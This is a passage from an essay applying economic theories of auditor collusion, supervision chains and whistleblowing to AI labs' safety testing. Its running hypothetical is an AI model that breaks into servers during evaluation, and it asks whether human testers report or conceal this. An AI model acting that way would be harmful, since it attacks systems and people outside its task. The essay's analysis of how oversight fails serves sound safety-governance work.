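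This is not an argument for leniency in general. Kofman and Lawarree also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot at stake. A bad report gives a manager no reason to behave if it has no consequences for him.

For a development team, the penalty is whatever it loses because of a finding, such as a planned launch or a bonus. A rule that automatically stops a launch after a tester breaks in therefore makes the tester's silence more valuable to the team. Anthropic's old promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards probably had the same effect.

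A lab can avoid much of the problem by punishing teams for hiding dangerous results instead of for having them, especially when someone is likely to discover what was hidden. If the lab charges the team 100 whenever the tester reports a dangerous result, silence avoids the charge, and the team's gain from silence rises from 100 to 200. If the lab charges the team 100 only when someone later discovers that it hid a result, the gain falls. With a 10% chance of discovery, the gain is 90, and the tester needs a reward of 55 to report. With a 50% chance, the gain is 50, and silence is worth 25 + 20 − 50 = −5 to the tester, who needs no reward.

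Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. They find that under the best contract for shareholders, external audits may be random. Random audits can be enough because the tester has to decide what to report before she knows whether anyone will check. With the numbers above, she would report without being paid extra if outsiders exposed 70% of hidden findings, so checking every review would add nothing.

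It is a strong assumption that external auditors never collude, since even an imaginary client swayed the professional auditors described earlier. An outside audit raises the chance of exposure only if the auditor can find what is missing. An auditor who reads the write-up but never asks for the logs would leave q roughly unchanged.

A random audit does little good if everyone expects the lab to cancel it. After a reassuring report, an audit takes time and money and will probably find nothing, so the lab is tempted to skip it. Khalil and Lawarree study a principal who cannot commit to auditing. They find that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, and that even very heavy penalties for fraud don't make such an audit worthwhile. They take this as a reason to use independent external auditors. A lab has the same problem if it can cancel outside checks when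 it is busy.

*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so she has to reward both to stop the dishonest ones taking bribes. If nine of ten testers would report a break-in without a reward, paying all ten 60 each to report it costs 600 and changes what one tester does. The principal can instead tolerate some collusion, but the dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent. A workshop owner might sensibly accept a few hidden faults to save the money, but a lab should pay the 600 if a single hidden finding could lead to a catastrophe.

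### Silence without a bargain

The tester and the head of development may collude without ever discussing it. *Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994) shows how an auditor can end up concealing bad news without a bribe or an enforceable agreement. The auditor earns more from her current client than she could elsewhere, so she wants the firm to hire her again. She keeps quiet because she knows the manager can drop her if he dislikes her report.

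The manager's threat to fire the auditor has to be believable, and he would gain little by firing her if shareholders took it as a sign that he had something to hide. So he needs other plausible reasons for the dismissal. Acemoglu concludes that giving auditors extra tasks makes collusion easier, because the manager can use those tasks to explain a dismissal. A tester who also helps the developers fix bugs could lose her place on the next project for being "slow", and no outsider would know that the real reason was the break-in.

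Collusion is also more likely when the auditor is subordinate to the person she checks and when auditors face little competition, and it can depend on what other auditors do. Of these factors, subordination matters most for a lab. The head of development may be able to reassign a tester without anyone else's approval if her manager reports to him.

Acemoglu's argument counts against simply raising w. A tester who expects a good bonus at every future launch has a more valuable job, and so more to lose if the head of development drops her. In Acemoglu's model, a flat fee with the threat of legal punishment controls auditors better than bonuses do. That fits how companies usually treated auditors when he wrote, but the threat depends on a court being able to establish that an auditor failed in her duty. It would be very hard to prove this of a tester who called a break-in a fluke.

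A reviewer and a development team can also collude before there is any result to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to let the agent reward the supervisor for not looking. For example, a tester might leave an awkward test off the plan in return for a favour. This leaves no log that she would have to delete or that an outsider could find, so she may be less likely to be exposed than if she hid a result. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision readily produces information. That might apply to a test that runs overnight, but one that needs two months of preparation is easier to leave out, and its absence is easier to explain.

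### Evidence that others can check

A reward for honest reports can backfire if nobody can verify them. Baliga points out that when information is soft, meaning unverifiable, a supervisor who found nothing can claim a finding and collect the reward. A lab could safely pay a tester for a break-in that her colleagues can reproduce. If it paid her the same amount for the opinion that a model is "Critical", it would also get that opinion about harmless models.

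Hard (verifiable) information makes collusion much less of a problem in some cases. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, considers a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort. If the supervisor's evidence is hard, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing, whatever kind of penalty the agent faces. Kessler concludes that a principal does better to monitor the agent's actions than to audit the agent's private information.

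This seems to conflict with Baliga's account, where the evidence was also hard but the principal had to pay $50. The difference is probably that a principal rarely has to pay for evidence of laziness. If she promises the supervisor a large reward for catching the agent idle, the agent works, and she never has to pay the reward. In Baliga's account, the supervisor looks for evidence that the work costs the agent little, which the agent can't change by behaving well. Sometimes the supervisor finds that evidence, and the principal has to pay.

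A lab has both kinds of problem. Whether the testers get the full version of the model depends on the developers' conduct. If the lab offers a large reward for proof that the developers withheld the full version, they will probably hand it over, and the lab won't have to pay the reward. But a model may be able to break into servers however well the developers behave, and a lab that wants to hear about it has to keep paying rewards. Kessler's result is therefore more encouraging about whether people follow the testing rules than about whether they report the test results.

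Collusion is harder to prevent when nobody can check the reviewer's judgement, but it can still be limited. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) study a supervisor who has a rough idea of the agent's production cost, which the agent knows exactly. This difference makes a deal harder to reach, because the supervisor wants to take as much as he can from the agent in return for a false report but doesn't know how much the agent has to gain. The two may therefore settle on a report that isn't the best one for them jointly, and the principal can take advantage of that.

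If the supervisor knows exactly what the agent knows, this friction disappears. The two act like one person, and the report becomes useless. The report is also useless if the supervisor knows nothing, so the principal does best with a supervisor who is well informed but not perfectly informed. For a lab, keeping facts from reviewers makes more sense when the facts are about the team than when they are about the AI model. Withholding facts about the model would be dangerous, because a tester who knows less about it may miss the break-in, and the developers may not know how dangerous the model is either. But the tester doesn't need to know how large a bonus depends on Friday's launch, and not knowing puts her in a worse position to bargain over it.

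Baliga also gets value from soft information by asking both parties separately. A lab might ask the tester and the head of development whether the model has crossed a threshold, without letting either see the other's answer. If they disagree, neither gets anything. If both say it has, the tester gets a reward, and if both say it hasn't, the team gets its launch. To persuade the tester to join in a false answer, the team would have to make up for her lost reward. Because part of every favour is wasted, doing so would use up everything the team stood to gain.

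The arrangement depends on the two having seen the same thing. Reasonable people can disagree about whether one server counts as "many" critical systems, and these rules would penalize both of them for disagreeing. The rules also permit tacit collusion, because if each expects the other to say that the model is safe, neither gains by saying otherwise.

### When the boss would rather not know

We have assumed so far that the principal wants to know the truth, but the chief executive may not, because a written finding can oblige the company to publish it or add safeguards. An executive who never hears about the break-in can launch on Friday without feeling they have done anything wrong.

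An executive still has good reasons to want to know. A model that attacks a customer's server in its first week will hurt the company and its share price, and he would much rather hear about the danger beforehand. OpenAI's leaders, for example, published the unwelcome finding about Astra. The temptation is probably greatest with dangers that are unlikely to appear while he is in charge and would mainly hurt other people.

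The condition for an honest report still holds if the executive in charge would rather not know about problems, but that same executive sets the reward, w. At the starting point in the table, the tester needs a reward of 60. An executive who doesn't want her report won't offer it, and he may let her know that he would prefer not to get one. People outside the lab can still raise the chance of exposure and the penalty. But if the outside auditors report only to the same executive, he can ignore them too.

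Tirole recognises that a supervisor can collude with the principal as well as with the agent. His examples are police and courts, and an army of conscripts. A conscript leaves after a year or two while the officers stay, so the officers have a longer relationship with each other and more opportunity to exchange favours at the conscript's expense. He adds that fixed rules can protect the person at the bottom. In a lab, by contrast, the people at risk would be outside the company rather than on the development team, and the executive, the reviewer and the developers might all be content with a quiet launch.

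This makes the economists' solutions hard to apply. Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, adds collusion between principal and supervisor to the standard model and finds that a firm does best to deter every kind of collusion. But a firm has a reason to prevent collusion when it bears the consequences itself. If outsiders would bear most of the harm, it may be in the firm's interest to allow collusion.

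Baliga controls the principal by taking a large sum of money from her whenever the supervisor and the agent give different answers, so she has no reason to bribe one of them to contradict the other. She could still bribe both, but in Baliga's model she would gain nothing, because the truth saves her money. A chief executive who wants to launch a model, however, gains if the tester and the head of development both say that it is safe, and he faces no penalty because their answers agree.

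It may be better to shift the roles up a level, making the public the principal, the lab's leadership the supervisor, and the development team the agent. Tirole treats state-owned companies in a similar way. The public is the real owner, officials supervise on its behalf, and the company's staff can reward a lenient official with votes, industrial peace or a later job. The public knows too little about the company to tell whether the official is doing his job.

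The public knows even less about what happens inside an AI lab, and it has no contract with the chief executive, so it can't pay him for an honest report or dismiss him for a false one. It can act only through the law, by making exposure more likely and the penalties larger. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would matter a great deal to a tester, but it is less than a millionth of the value of a company worth about $2 trillion.

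## Do more reviewers or more levels of review help?

A lab that doesn't want to rely on one tester's honesty can add people either in a chain, where each manager passes a warning to the next, or in parallel, where several reviewers examine the same AI model and each can take a warning directly to the lab's leaders. These two arrangements can give very different protection, even with the same number of people.

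### The arithmetic of four reviewers

Suppose that news of the overnight break-in must pass through the tester, her team lead, a review group and an executive before it reaches the board. If each of the four independently has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of passing it on intact, the chance that the board hears of it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. None of them has to be especially dishonest, since some of the failures could come from haste or a clumsy summary. Removing two of the levels would raise that chance to 64%.

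In another case, four reviewers all see the log and can all go to the board, but they are more timid, and each reports the break-in with a probability of only 0.5. If they decide independently, the probability that all four stay silent is 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06, so the board hears about the break-in 94% of the time. For the chain to do as well, each person in it would have to pass on more than 98% of warnings.

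But people who share an employer, a deadline and a share price may not decide independently. Suppose a shared pressure silences all four in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, each reports with probability 5/6, so each one's overall rate is still 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. The chance that at least one of them reports is now

0.6 × (1 − (1/6)⁴) ≈ 0.60

or 60%. Anyone who studied the reviewers one at a time would see no difference from the independent group, because each still reports half the time.

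Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all face the same pressure to stay silent. If that pressure silences everyone in 40% of cases, even a hundred reviewers would get a warning through at most 60% of the time. Two independent reviewers who each report half the time would get it through 75% of the time. A lab therefore gains more from one reviewer who doesn't share the others' reasons for silence than from dozens who do.

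Shared pressure does less harm in a chain, because one silent manager is enough to stop a warning, whether or not the others would have stayed silent too. If the managers at all four levels stay silent on the same 20% of occasions, the warning arrives 80% of the time, compared with 41% if each independently stays silent 20% of the time. Even the 80% rate is no better than that of a single level.

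A chain is better at filtering out false alarms. If four independent reviewers report to the board in parallel, and each wrongly reports a danger in 5% of harmless models, the board will hear a false alarm for about 19% of those models. An executive who hears false alarms that often may stop listening. In a chain, a careful team lead can catch the mistake before it goes further. A lab could get some of this benefit in parallel review by asking for evidence that colleagues can reproduce, though that would do little for warnings that rest on judgement.

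A large audience does not provide parallel review if everyone reads the same document. The 200 or more Anthropic employees who receive the unredacted Risk Report would probably all miss anything it omits.

### Two auditors who check each other

The case for parallel review is stronger when the development team is trying to suppress a finding. In a chain, the team has to win over only one person and can choose the most willing, whereas in parallel review it has to win over everyone who saw the log.

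*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) studies a principal who can't find an honest auditor. She sends two auditors to check the same agent at the same time and compares their reports. This avoids an endless chain in which each auditor needs another to watch them. If the reports agree, she pays the auditors only their normal wages. If they differ, she rewards the auditor who has evidence of a problem and penalizes the other.

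Suppose the tester and a colleague both see the break-in, and hiding it is worth 100 to the development team (in thousands of dollars, with invented numbers as before). The team needs both to stay silent, so it can offer each a favour worth up to 50. The lab sets the reward and the penalty at 60. The table shows what the tester gains, beyond her salary, from each choice.

| | Colleague reports | Colleague stays silent |
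|---|---|---|
| Tester reports | 0 | 60 |
| Tester stays silent | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Each auditor does better by reporting, whatever the other does. To change their minds, the team would have to offer each of them at least 60, or 120 in total, which is more than the secret is worth. So both report, their reports agree, and the lab never has to pay the reward. In this model, the lab pays only the second auditor's wage, instead of the full 100 it would have to pay a single auditor for an honest report.

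The weakness is that both reviewers would do better if both stayed silent, since each would get 50 instead of nothing. Anything that helps them trust each other can therefore bring collusion back. Kofman and Lawarrée say that the auditors must not be able to communicate, and that collusion is more likely if the auditors play the same game repeatedly. They think it reasonable to assume that auditors can't communicate when the principal can choose from a very large pool, as a government or a big company might. A lab may have only a few people who can test for advanced cyberattacks, and they probably talk every day and work together on every launch.

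Reviewers who own shares have more reason to stay silent. If the launch would also add 20 to the value of each reviewer's shares, joint silence is worth 70 to each, more than the reward of 60. Each will then stay silent if she expects the other to.

The arrangement also assumes that both auditors always discover the truth. If the AI model breaks in on only one attempt in ten, the tester's colleague might test honestly and still find nothing, and the lab would punish him for bad luck. The lab could avoid this by penalising him only if his own logs contain a break-in that he didn't report.

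Paying two people to do every test is expensive, so a lab might prefer to send the second reviewer only occasionally and make the penalty heavier. Kofman and Lawarrée find that this can fail however heavy the penalty is, because if each auditor expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be caught. Telling both auditors who goes first doesn't help either, because the agent can then give the first one a token bribe and save the rest for the second.

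Their solution is to tell the second auditor his position only some of the time, without letting the agent know when. An auditor who knows he is second also knows the first one lied, because otherwise the principal would not have sent him. He is sure of the reward if he reports, so he wants a larger bribe than the agent can afford after paying the first auditor. The first auditor now risks punishment, so a heavier penalty does deter him. In the example above, if the lab sends a second reviewer half the time and tells him his position on half of those occasions, a reward of 85 and a penalty of 220 would be enough by Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas.

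The earlier failure depends on their assumption that the reward can't exceed what the agent stands to lose. They make it because a larger reward would tempt the agent and an auditor to stage an offence and split the money. They also suggest that two internal auditors would be most useful in organisations that can't let outsiders in. Their example is the US tax service, whose staff may not show tax returns to anyone outside the Treasury. A lab that won't share its most sensitive test results is in a similar position.

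### Dividing the work

Reviewers can also examine different things, with one measuring what the AI model can do and another testing its safeguards. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) study regulators who are all willing to collude with the company they regulate. They find that dividing tasks and sources of information among several regulators can limit capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company's interests.

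The division works by keeping each regulator ignorant of what the others know. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) explain in *The Public Management of Risk* that this ignorance makes each regulator's secret deal with the company less efficient. For example, hiding the break-in might be worth 100 to the development team if the safeguards are sound, but only 20 if another reviewer has found a fault in them that will delay the launch anyway. If the tester knew that the safeguards were sound, she could ask for up to 100. If she doesn't know and wants to be sure that the team will accept her price, she can ask for only 20, which the lab can outbid with a reward just above 20.

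Laffont and Martimort's result covers this cautious kind of bargaining, where the regulator asks for something the company will accept whatever its situation. It doesn't cover a tester who asks for 100 and risks a refusal. The reviewers also have to be separated in practice, because two reviewers who talk to each other can easily work out how much their silence is worth.

Hiriart and colleagues apply the idea to accidents. In their model, an official may inspect a company's precautions, and the same official or a different one may investigate if an accident happens. If one official does both, the company can spread its favours over more occasions. They assume that several small favours are easier to hide than a large one, so this makes collusion easier. A separate investigator might uncover both the poor precautions and the deal with the inspector, which makes it riskier for the company to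 reward the inspector. They find that using separate officials helps to prevent capture and makes it worthwhile to investigate more often.

Hiriart and colleagues give two examples of governments changing who investigates accidents. Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, ran airports, licensed airlines and investigated crashes. Growing concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy instead merged the office that wrote its nuclear safety guidance with the one that investigated accidents. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that the merger was wise. Their argument suggests that the people at a lab who approved an AI model's launch shouldn't lead the investigation if the model later attacks a customer's server.

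Splitting a job among several people also has drawbacks. Hiriart and colleagues discuss an older model by the economists Shleifer and Vishny, in which several officials each demand their own bribe and the total becomes excessive. They find the model more convincing for countries with weak institutions. For a lab, gaps between reviewers are probably a bigger risk. Someone who tests only the safeguards may not know that the AI model has a skill the safeguards weren't designed for, and the person who measured the skill may assume that the safeguards cover it.

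Some evidence comes from outside the models. In *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, Marín Uribe and Sicotte test Laffont and Martimort's theory by looking at how investors reacted when a reorganisation of the US maritime bureaucracy divided one agency's duties between two. They find strong evidence that investors expected the split to hurt ocean shipping companies, and some evidence that industries that export more than they import benefited.

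This is what we would expect if the carriers had too much influence over the single agency. But the study measures what investors expected, and doesn't show directly that either new agency was harder to capture. Investors might also have expected tougher regulation because the new regulator would have fewer other duties. President Kennedy made a similar argument when he reorganised the maritime agencies in 1961. He told Congress that mixing regulation with promotion of the industry had led to "serious inadequacies", particularly in regulation (U.S. Code, 1961). Reviewers who also help to prepare a launch could have the same problem even if nobody offers them a favour.

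### A chain of people checking each other

A chain can also determine who checks whom, instead of who passes messages to whom. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (September 2026), Ichihashi, Li and Zou imagine a lead scientist whose team works on related problems, such as neighbouring parts of a program. She fully understands only her own part. Team members who do the work learn the correct answer for their part, which is usually the same as the answer for neighbouring parts. Those who don't send in a guess. Everyone reports directly to the lead, so no manager can hold up a report, and she can base people's pay on whether their reports agree.

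The lead wants everyone to work even if they aren't sure that their colleagues will. The cheapest way to do this is a chain of checks. She first checks the person whose work is closest to her own against what she already knows. That person now has a reason to work whatever anyone else does, so she can use his report to check the next person, and so on.

Suppose that doing the work costs each person $1,000 of effort, that honest reports from neighbours agree 90% of the time, and that a guess agrees 50% of the time. A bonus of just over $2,500 for agreeing makes working better than guessing, because at exactly $2,500 the two pay the same (0.9 × $2,500 − $1,000 = 0.5 × $2,500). If the lead instead compared her answer with that of someone two steps away, honest reports would agree only 82% of the time, and the bonus would have to be just over $3,125.

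Letting neighbours check each other in both directions would be cheaper still, but the whole team may then do nothing, because neither neighbour gains by working if each expects the other to guess. The one-way chain prevents this outcome, which is much like tacit collusion in that nobody has to agree to it.

In a chain, the lead also assigns too many people to familiar problems, because their work is easier to check when it is close to something she already understands. This could be serious in a safety review. A head of safety who is an expert on cyberattacks might have plenty of people testing for cyberattacks and too few looking for dangers that nobody has thought of.

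Ichihashi and colleagues suggest keeping assignments secret and occasionally giving two people the same task. Since each person knows that someone else may have the same task, a large bonus for matching reports gives everyone a reason to make an effort. In theory, this removes nearly all of the distortion, but it requires very large, very rare payments, and it is hard to keep assignments secret from people who share equipment. A lab could still use part of the idea by sometimes giving two testers the same test without telling them.

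The authors acknowledge that their chain leaves out collusion, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to use it in a safety review. In the example, a team member who does the work earns $1,250 on average after subtracting the cost of his effort. If he does nothing and copies the answer of the colleague who checks him, he gets the full $2,500. She loses nothing by telling him, because her own bonus depends on the person above her. The lead then sees two reports that agree perfectly but learns nothing about the team member's part of the work.

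If co-workers can talk but can't pay each other, Ichihashi and colleagues suggest penalising reports that match too closely. They consider bribes a more serious problem, which might require giving people higher up the chain rewards large enough to outweigh any bribe from the people they check.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of guardians who watch each other and have no ethical motives. Any two neighbours can make a deal to avoid a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off. Under these assumptions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. A lab can't offer unlimited bonuses or do much worse to a tester than dismiss her, so if everyone in the chain cared only about money, adding another level wouldn't make monitoring work. Review may work better than the model implies if reviewers care about safety, but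 the lab would then be relying on their consciences more than on the chain.

*Redundant Bureaucracy or Efficient Supervision* (Xiong 2022), an unrefereed term paper, compares the two arrangements. In Xiong's model, adding a second supervisor alongside the first always helps the principal, because the second sometimes finds evidence that the first missed. Adding someone to check the first supervisor's reports helps only if that supervisor is good enough at finding evidence, and adding a further level above that never helps. But Xiong assumes that parallel supervisors find evidence independently and that a supervisor who finds nothing costs nothing. Neither assumption is likely to be true at a lab, so the result gives only weak support for parallel review.

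### When a coalition of reviewers holds or breaks

A coalition that depends on favours is harder to hold together as it grows. If hiding the break-in is worth 100 to the development team and each reviewer wants a favour worth 30, the team gains from a deal with three reviewers but not with four. Adding reviewers helps in this way only if each of them can reach the top without going through the others. If all four report to the same team lead, the development team can ignore them and make a deal with the lead.

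Silence is harder to break up when reviewers don't need favours to stay quiet. If four reviewers say nothing because they all believe that a delay would help a more reckless rival, a fifth who believes the same will also stay quiet. The lab needs a reviewer who doesn't share that belief, or who loses nothing if the launch is late.

A coalition of reviewers is stronger when they have known each other for a long time, as is a deal between one reviewer and a development team. Keeping assignments secret weakens the coalition, because reviewers who don't know who else is running the same test can't be sure that everyone who knows about the break-in has agreed to hide it.

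The group also has to keep its secret over time. Suppose four colleagues besides the tester know about the break-in, and each has a 10% chance every year of telling an outsider. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody has talked after three years is 0.9¹² = 0.28, so the chance of exposure is 72%. That is slightly above the 70% at which the tester in the earlier example would report without a reward. Exposure is much less likely if the same loyalty keeps all four quiet.

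Whether more reviewers help also depends on whether the evidence can be reproduced. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici asks whether people can learn the truth when it reaches them through a series of self-interested individuals who can easily manipulate it. He finds that it depends on how much evidence is available, and he contrasts reproducible scientific evidence with the evidence a crime leaves behind. The break-in is closer to a scientific result because another reviewer can run the test again next month if the tester deletes her log. The coalition therefore has to win over everyone who might ever repeat the test. An AI model that does something alarming once during a training run may leave only one log, and if the person who holds it deletes it, later reviewers may have nothing to find.

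## When will an insider speak up, and when will colleagues agree?

The tester can report the break-in to the board even if her team lead would rather she didn't. But the head of development may find out and punish her, and the colleagues who saw the same log may decline to confirm it. Economists have modeled both problems and find that two obvious remedies, acting on every report and protecting the person who makes it, can do less good than we might expect.

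### How an investigation gives the reporter away

If a lab investigates every report but never investigates a team without one, the head of development can infer from an investigation that somebody complained, and may have only three people to suspect. Chassang and Padró I Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study a principal who relies on reports from an insider, whom the accused can threaten to punish if an investigation starts. They find that principals who respond too readily to reports stop receiving them.

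Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab investigates 90% of the time when the tester reports a hidden result and 10% when she says nothing. The head of development can't see what she told the board, so he punishes her whenever the lab investigates, and she loses 100 each time he does. Her expected loss is 90 if she reports and 10 if she doesn't, so reporting adds 80. If the lab instead investigates 50% of the time after a report and 30% after silence, reporting adds only 20.

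The benefit of reporting also falls, because her report now has less effect on whether anyone investigates. Suppose an investigation into a real problem is worth 60 to her if she reported it, but only 20 if she didn't, since she would have to explain her silence. The table compares what reporting adds on each side.

| Chance of investigation after a report | After silence | Added cost of reporting | Added benefit | What she does |
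|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80 | 52 | Stays silent |
| 50% | 30% | 20 | 24 | Reports |
| 100% | 60% | 40 | 48 | Reports |

If an investigation were worth 60 to her regardless of what she had said, the benefit would shrink in proportion to the cost, and she would stay silent in all three cases. So bringing the two rates closer changes her mind only if she cares about having told the truth or about being caught hiding it.

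As Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) explain in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, an earlier version of the paper, a threat places very little burden on the head of development when investigators respond only to reports. If the tester stays silent, no investigators come and he never has to carry it out. If he offers her a favour instead, he has to provide it every time she keeps quiet. But if the lab also investigates teams that nobody has complained about, he will sometimes have to punish a tester who kept his secret.

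Suppose he loses 100 if there is an investigation and another 30 if he punishes the tester, because punishing her deprives him of a good colleague and leads other people to ask questions. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a threat that silences her reduces his expected loss from 90 to 13 (10% of 130). At 50% and 30%, the threat still helps him a little, reducing his expected loss from 50 to 39. At 50% and 40%, it raises his expected loss from 50 to 52, so he does better to let her speak.

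### The price of giving her cover

This cover makes the lab's investigations less targeted. Suppose that in ten of 100 launches the team is hiding something. If the lab uses the 90% and 10% rates and every insider is honest, it finds nine of the ten problems with 18 investigations. If fear keeps all the insiders quiet, it finds one problem with ten investigations. If the lab uses rates of 50% and 30% and every insider is honest, it finds five problems with 32 investigations, 27 of them into teams that have done nothing wrong.

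Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise principals to first give people enough cover that they report, and then raise both investigation rates in proportion. Raising them from 50% and 30% to 100% and 60% keeps the ratio at five to three, so an investigation reveals no more than before about who spoke. The lab now finds all ten problems but must carry out 64 investigations.

In the basic version of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the most efficient policy leaves some reports uninvestigated so that the principal disturbs fewer innocent people. A lab could hardly justify ignoring half of its warnings about a dangerous model. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recognise that a government may not want to appear to tolerate corruption, and suggest that it can choose only among policies that investigate every complaint. A lab that did this would also have to check many launches that nobody has complained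 about. These random audits would protect people who report as well as deter concealment.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to the amount of misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under any single investigation policy, a given number of complaints is compatible with any amount of misconduct, because silence may mean that all is well or that everyone is afraid. The principal can learn something by changing the policy. If she raises both investigation rates in proportion and the share of teams with a complaint falls from 30% to 10%, then at least 20% of teams must have stopped misbehaving, since the insiders' reasons for speaking haven't changed. At a lab, this would measure how often teams hide results but not how dangerous the models are, because investigating a team more often doesn't make its model less able to break into a server.

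Cover also protects people who lie. A developer who wants a rival team's reserved computing power could report a problem that doesn't exist and then claim the investigation started by chance. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's later results allow for such malicious reporters, but the lab still has to spend time on their complaints.

### Does cover work in practice?

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give an anecdote about the British body that reviewed company accounts. Until 2004, it investigated only when it received a credible complaint. It then began checking 180 to 270 companies a year, even if nobody had complained. Complaints rose from an average of four a year between 1999 and 2004 to about 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. An auditor whose client was investigated could now plausibly deny having reported the client. But European accounting standards were changing at the same time, and Chassang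 and Padró i Miquel say the example can't establish what caused the rise.

An experiment gives better evidence. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so nobody who saw a "yes" could tell whether the worker had said it.

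Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from the 1.5% of workers who reported it under direct questioning. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8%, and reports of threatening behaviour by 45%, from 9.9%. Two gentler measures, friendly conversation before the questions and not recording each worker's team, had no significant effect. The researchers can correct the totals for the false complaints. If the software turns 20% of answers into complaints and 28% of the recorded answers are complaints, the true rate is 10%, which is the extra 8 points divided by the 80% of answers that the software left alone.

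A lab could use this method to ask reviewers whether anyone has pressed them to soften a finding. It would be much less useful for reporting the finding itself. The workers answered yes-or-no questions, but the tester has to describe the server, the flaw and the model's method before anyone can act on her report. If only she and two colleagues have seen the log, those details identify her almost as well as her name would.

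### Whether colleagues back a report

Even if the tester speaks, management may not believe her until somebody else confirms her story. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, argues that reformers of Britain's National Health Service have neglected the people who could confirm a whistleblower's story. For thirty years, public inquiries have found that hospitals ignored warnings and punished the staff who gave them, and governments have mostly responded by trying to protect whistleblowers better.

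Ercole's model has a whistleblower, the managers of a hospital trust (an organisation that runs hospitals) and a large group of colleagues. The whistleblower reports a problem. Each colleague has a slightly different impression of how serious it is, and decides whether to back the report, stay silent or work against it. The managers see how many people back the report and then accept or reject it. Leaving aside for now those who work against it, colleagues back a report if the problem seems more serious than a cutoff, θ*, where

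θ* = (1/B)[k + φH + (s*/(1 − s*))Δ]

B is the credit a colleague gets, per unit of severity, for backing a report that management accepts. When B is higher, colleagues will back reports of less serious problems. k is the direct burden of giving support, such as the time it takes and the friction it causes.

φH is the cost of drawing attention to oneself. H is the harm a witness would suffer if investigators examined the witness's own conduct, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of that scrutiny a witness attracts by coming forward. For example, a nurse who confirms that a ward was unsafe may have to explain why she worked there for a year without saying so. If she says nothing, nobody is likely to ask.

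s* is the share of colleagues who must back the report before management accepts it. Δ is how much better off a colleague is for having stayed silent if management rejects the report. Someone who backed it has gone to trouble for nothing and damaged their reputation, while someone who stayed silent may have pleased the boss. Ercole subtracts the blame that silent colleagues can expect if the truth comes out later.

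A colleague exactly at the cutoff puts the odds that the report fails at s*/(1 − s*). This colleague can't predict what the others will do and, in Ercole's model, treats every level of support from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If management requires half of the colleagues to agree, the report has a 50% chance of succeeding. If it requires three-quarters, the chance is 25%, so the odds of failure are three to one.

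If B = 1, k = 1, φH = 2, s* = 0.5 and Δ = 3, the cutoff is 1 + 2 + (1 × 3) = 6. At a severity of 6, a supporter gains 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 if management accepts the report and ends up 3 worse off than a silent colleague if management rejects it. The two outcomes are equally likely, so support and silence are equally attractive. The table shows how the cutoff changes.

| Situation | k + φH + odds × Δ | Cutoff |
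|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| Protection for the whistleblower alone | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| Amnesty for witnesses | 1 + 0 + 3 | 4 |
| Management wants 75% of colleagues to agree | 1 + 2 + 9 | 12 |
| Management wants only 25% to agree | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 |

Protecting the whistleblower leaves the cutoff at 6. Her punishment doesn't appear in the formula because her colleagues are thinking about what will happen to themselves. But protection does affect whether she reports. Suppose she values an accepted report at 10, the effort of reporting at −1, and the punishment for a rejected report at −10. She then needs a 55% chance of success before she will report. If the law removes the punishment, she needs only a 10% chance. If the real chance is 20%, protection persuades her to report, but management still rejects four reports out of five. Ercole concludes that we should judge a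 reform by how many reports management accepts, not by how many people make one.

Heavier legal penalties for managers who ignore warnings don't help much either if ignored warnings rarely come to light. A manager weighs the penalty by the chance of exposure, and no realistic fine is large enough to make up for a chance close to zero.

### Amnesty for witnesses

Ercole proposes giving colleagues immunity from the consequences of an investigation if they voluntarily back a report. This removes φH and lowers the cutoff to 4, so colleagues would support reports of problems between 4 and 6 that they would otherwise ignore. He takes the idea from competition law, where the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel can escape punishment. Immunity also makes it safer for colleagues to agree openly to come forward together, so that none of them has to act without knowing what the others will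 do.

A milder measure is to change the order of an investigation. If investigators first announce that the whole team is under suspicion and then ask for witnesses, everyone has a reason to keep quiet. Ercole suggests that investigators first establish whether the problem lies with one person or the whole system, and take evidence on terms that separate it from the witness's own conduct. This reduces φ without promising immunity.

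At an AI lab, amnesty would be easy to defend for a tester who had approved a hasty test plan and now wants to say that it missed something, but harder to defend for someone who had deleted a log. A narrow amnesty would leave the people with the most to hide, who may also know the most, as afraid as before.

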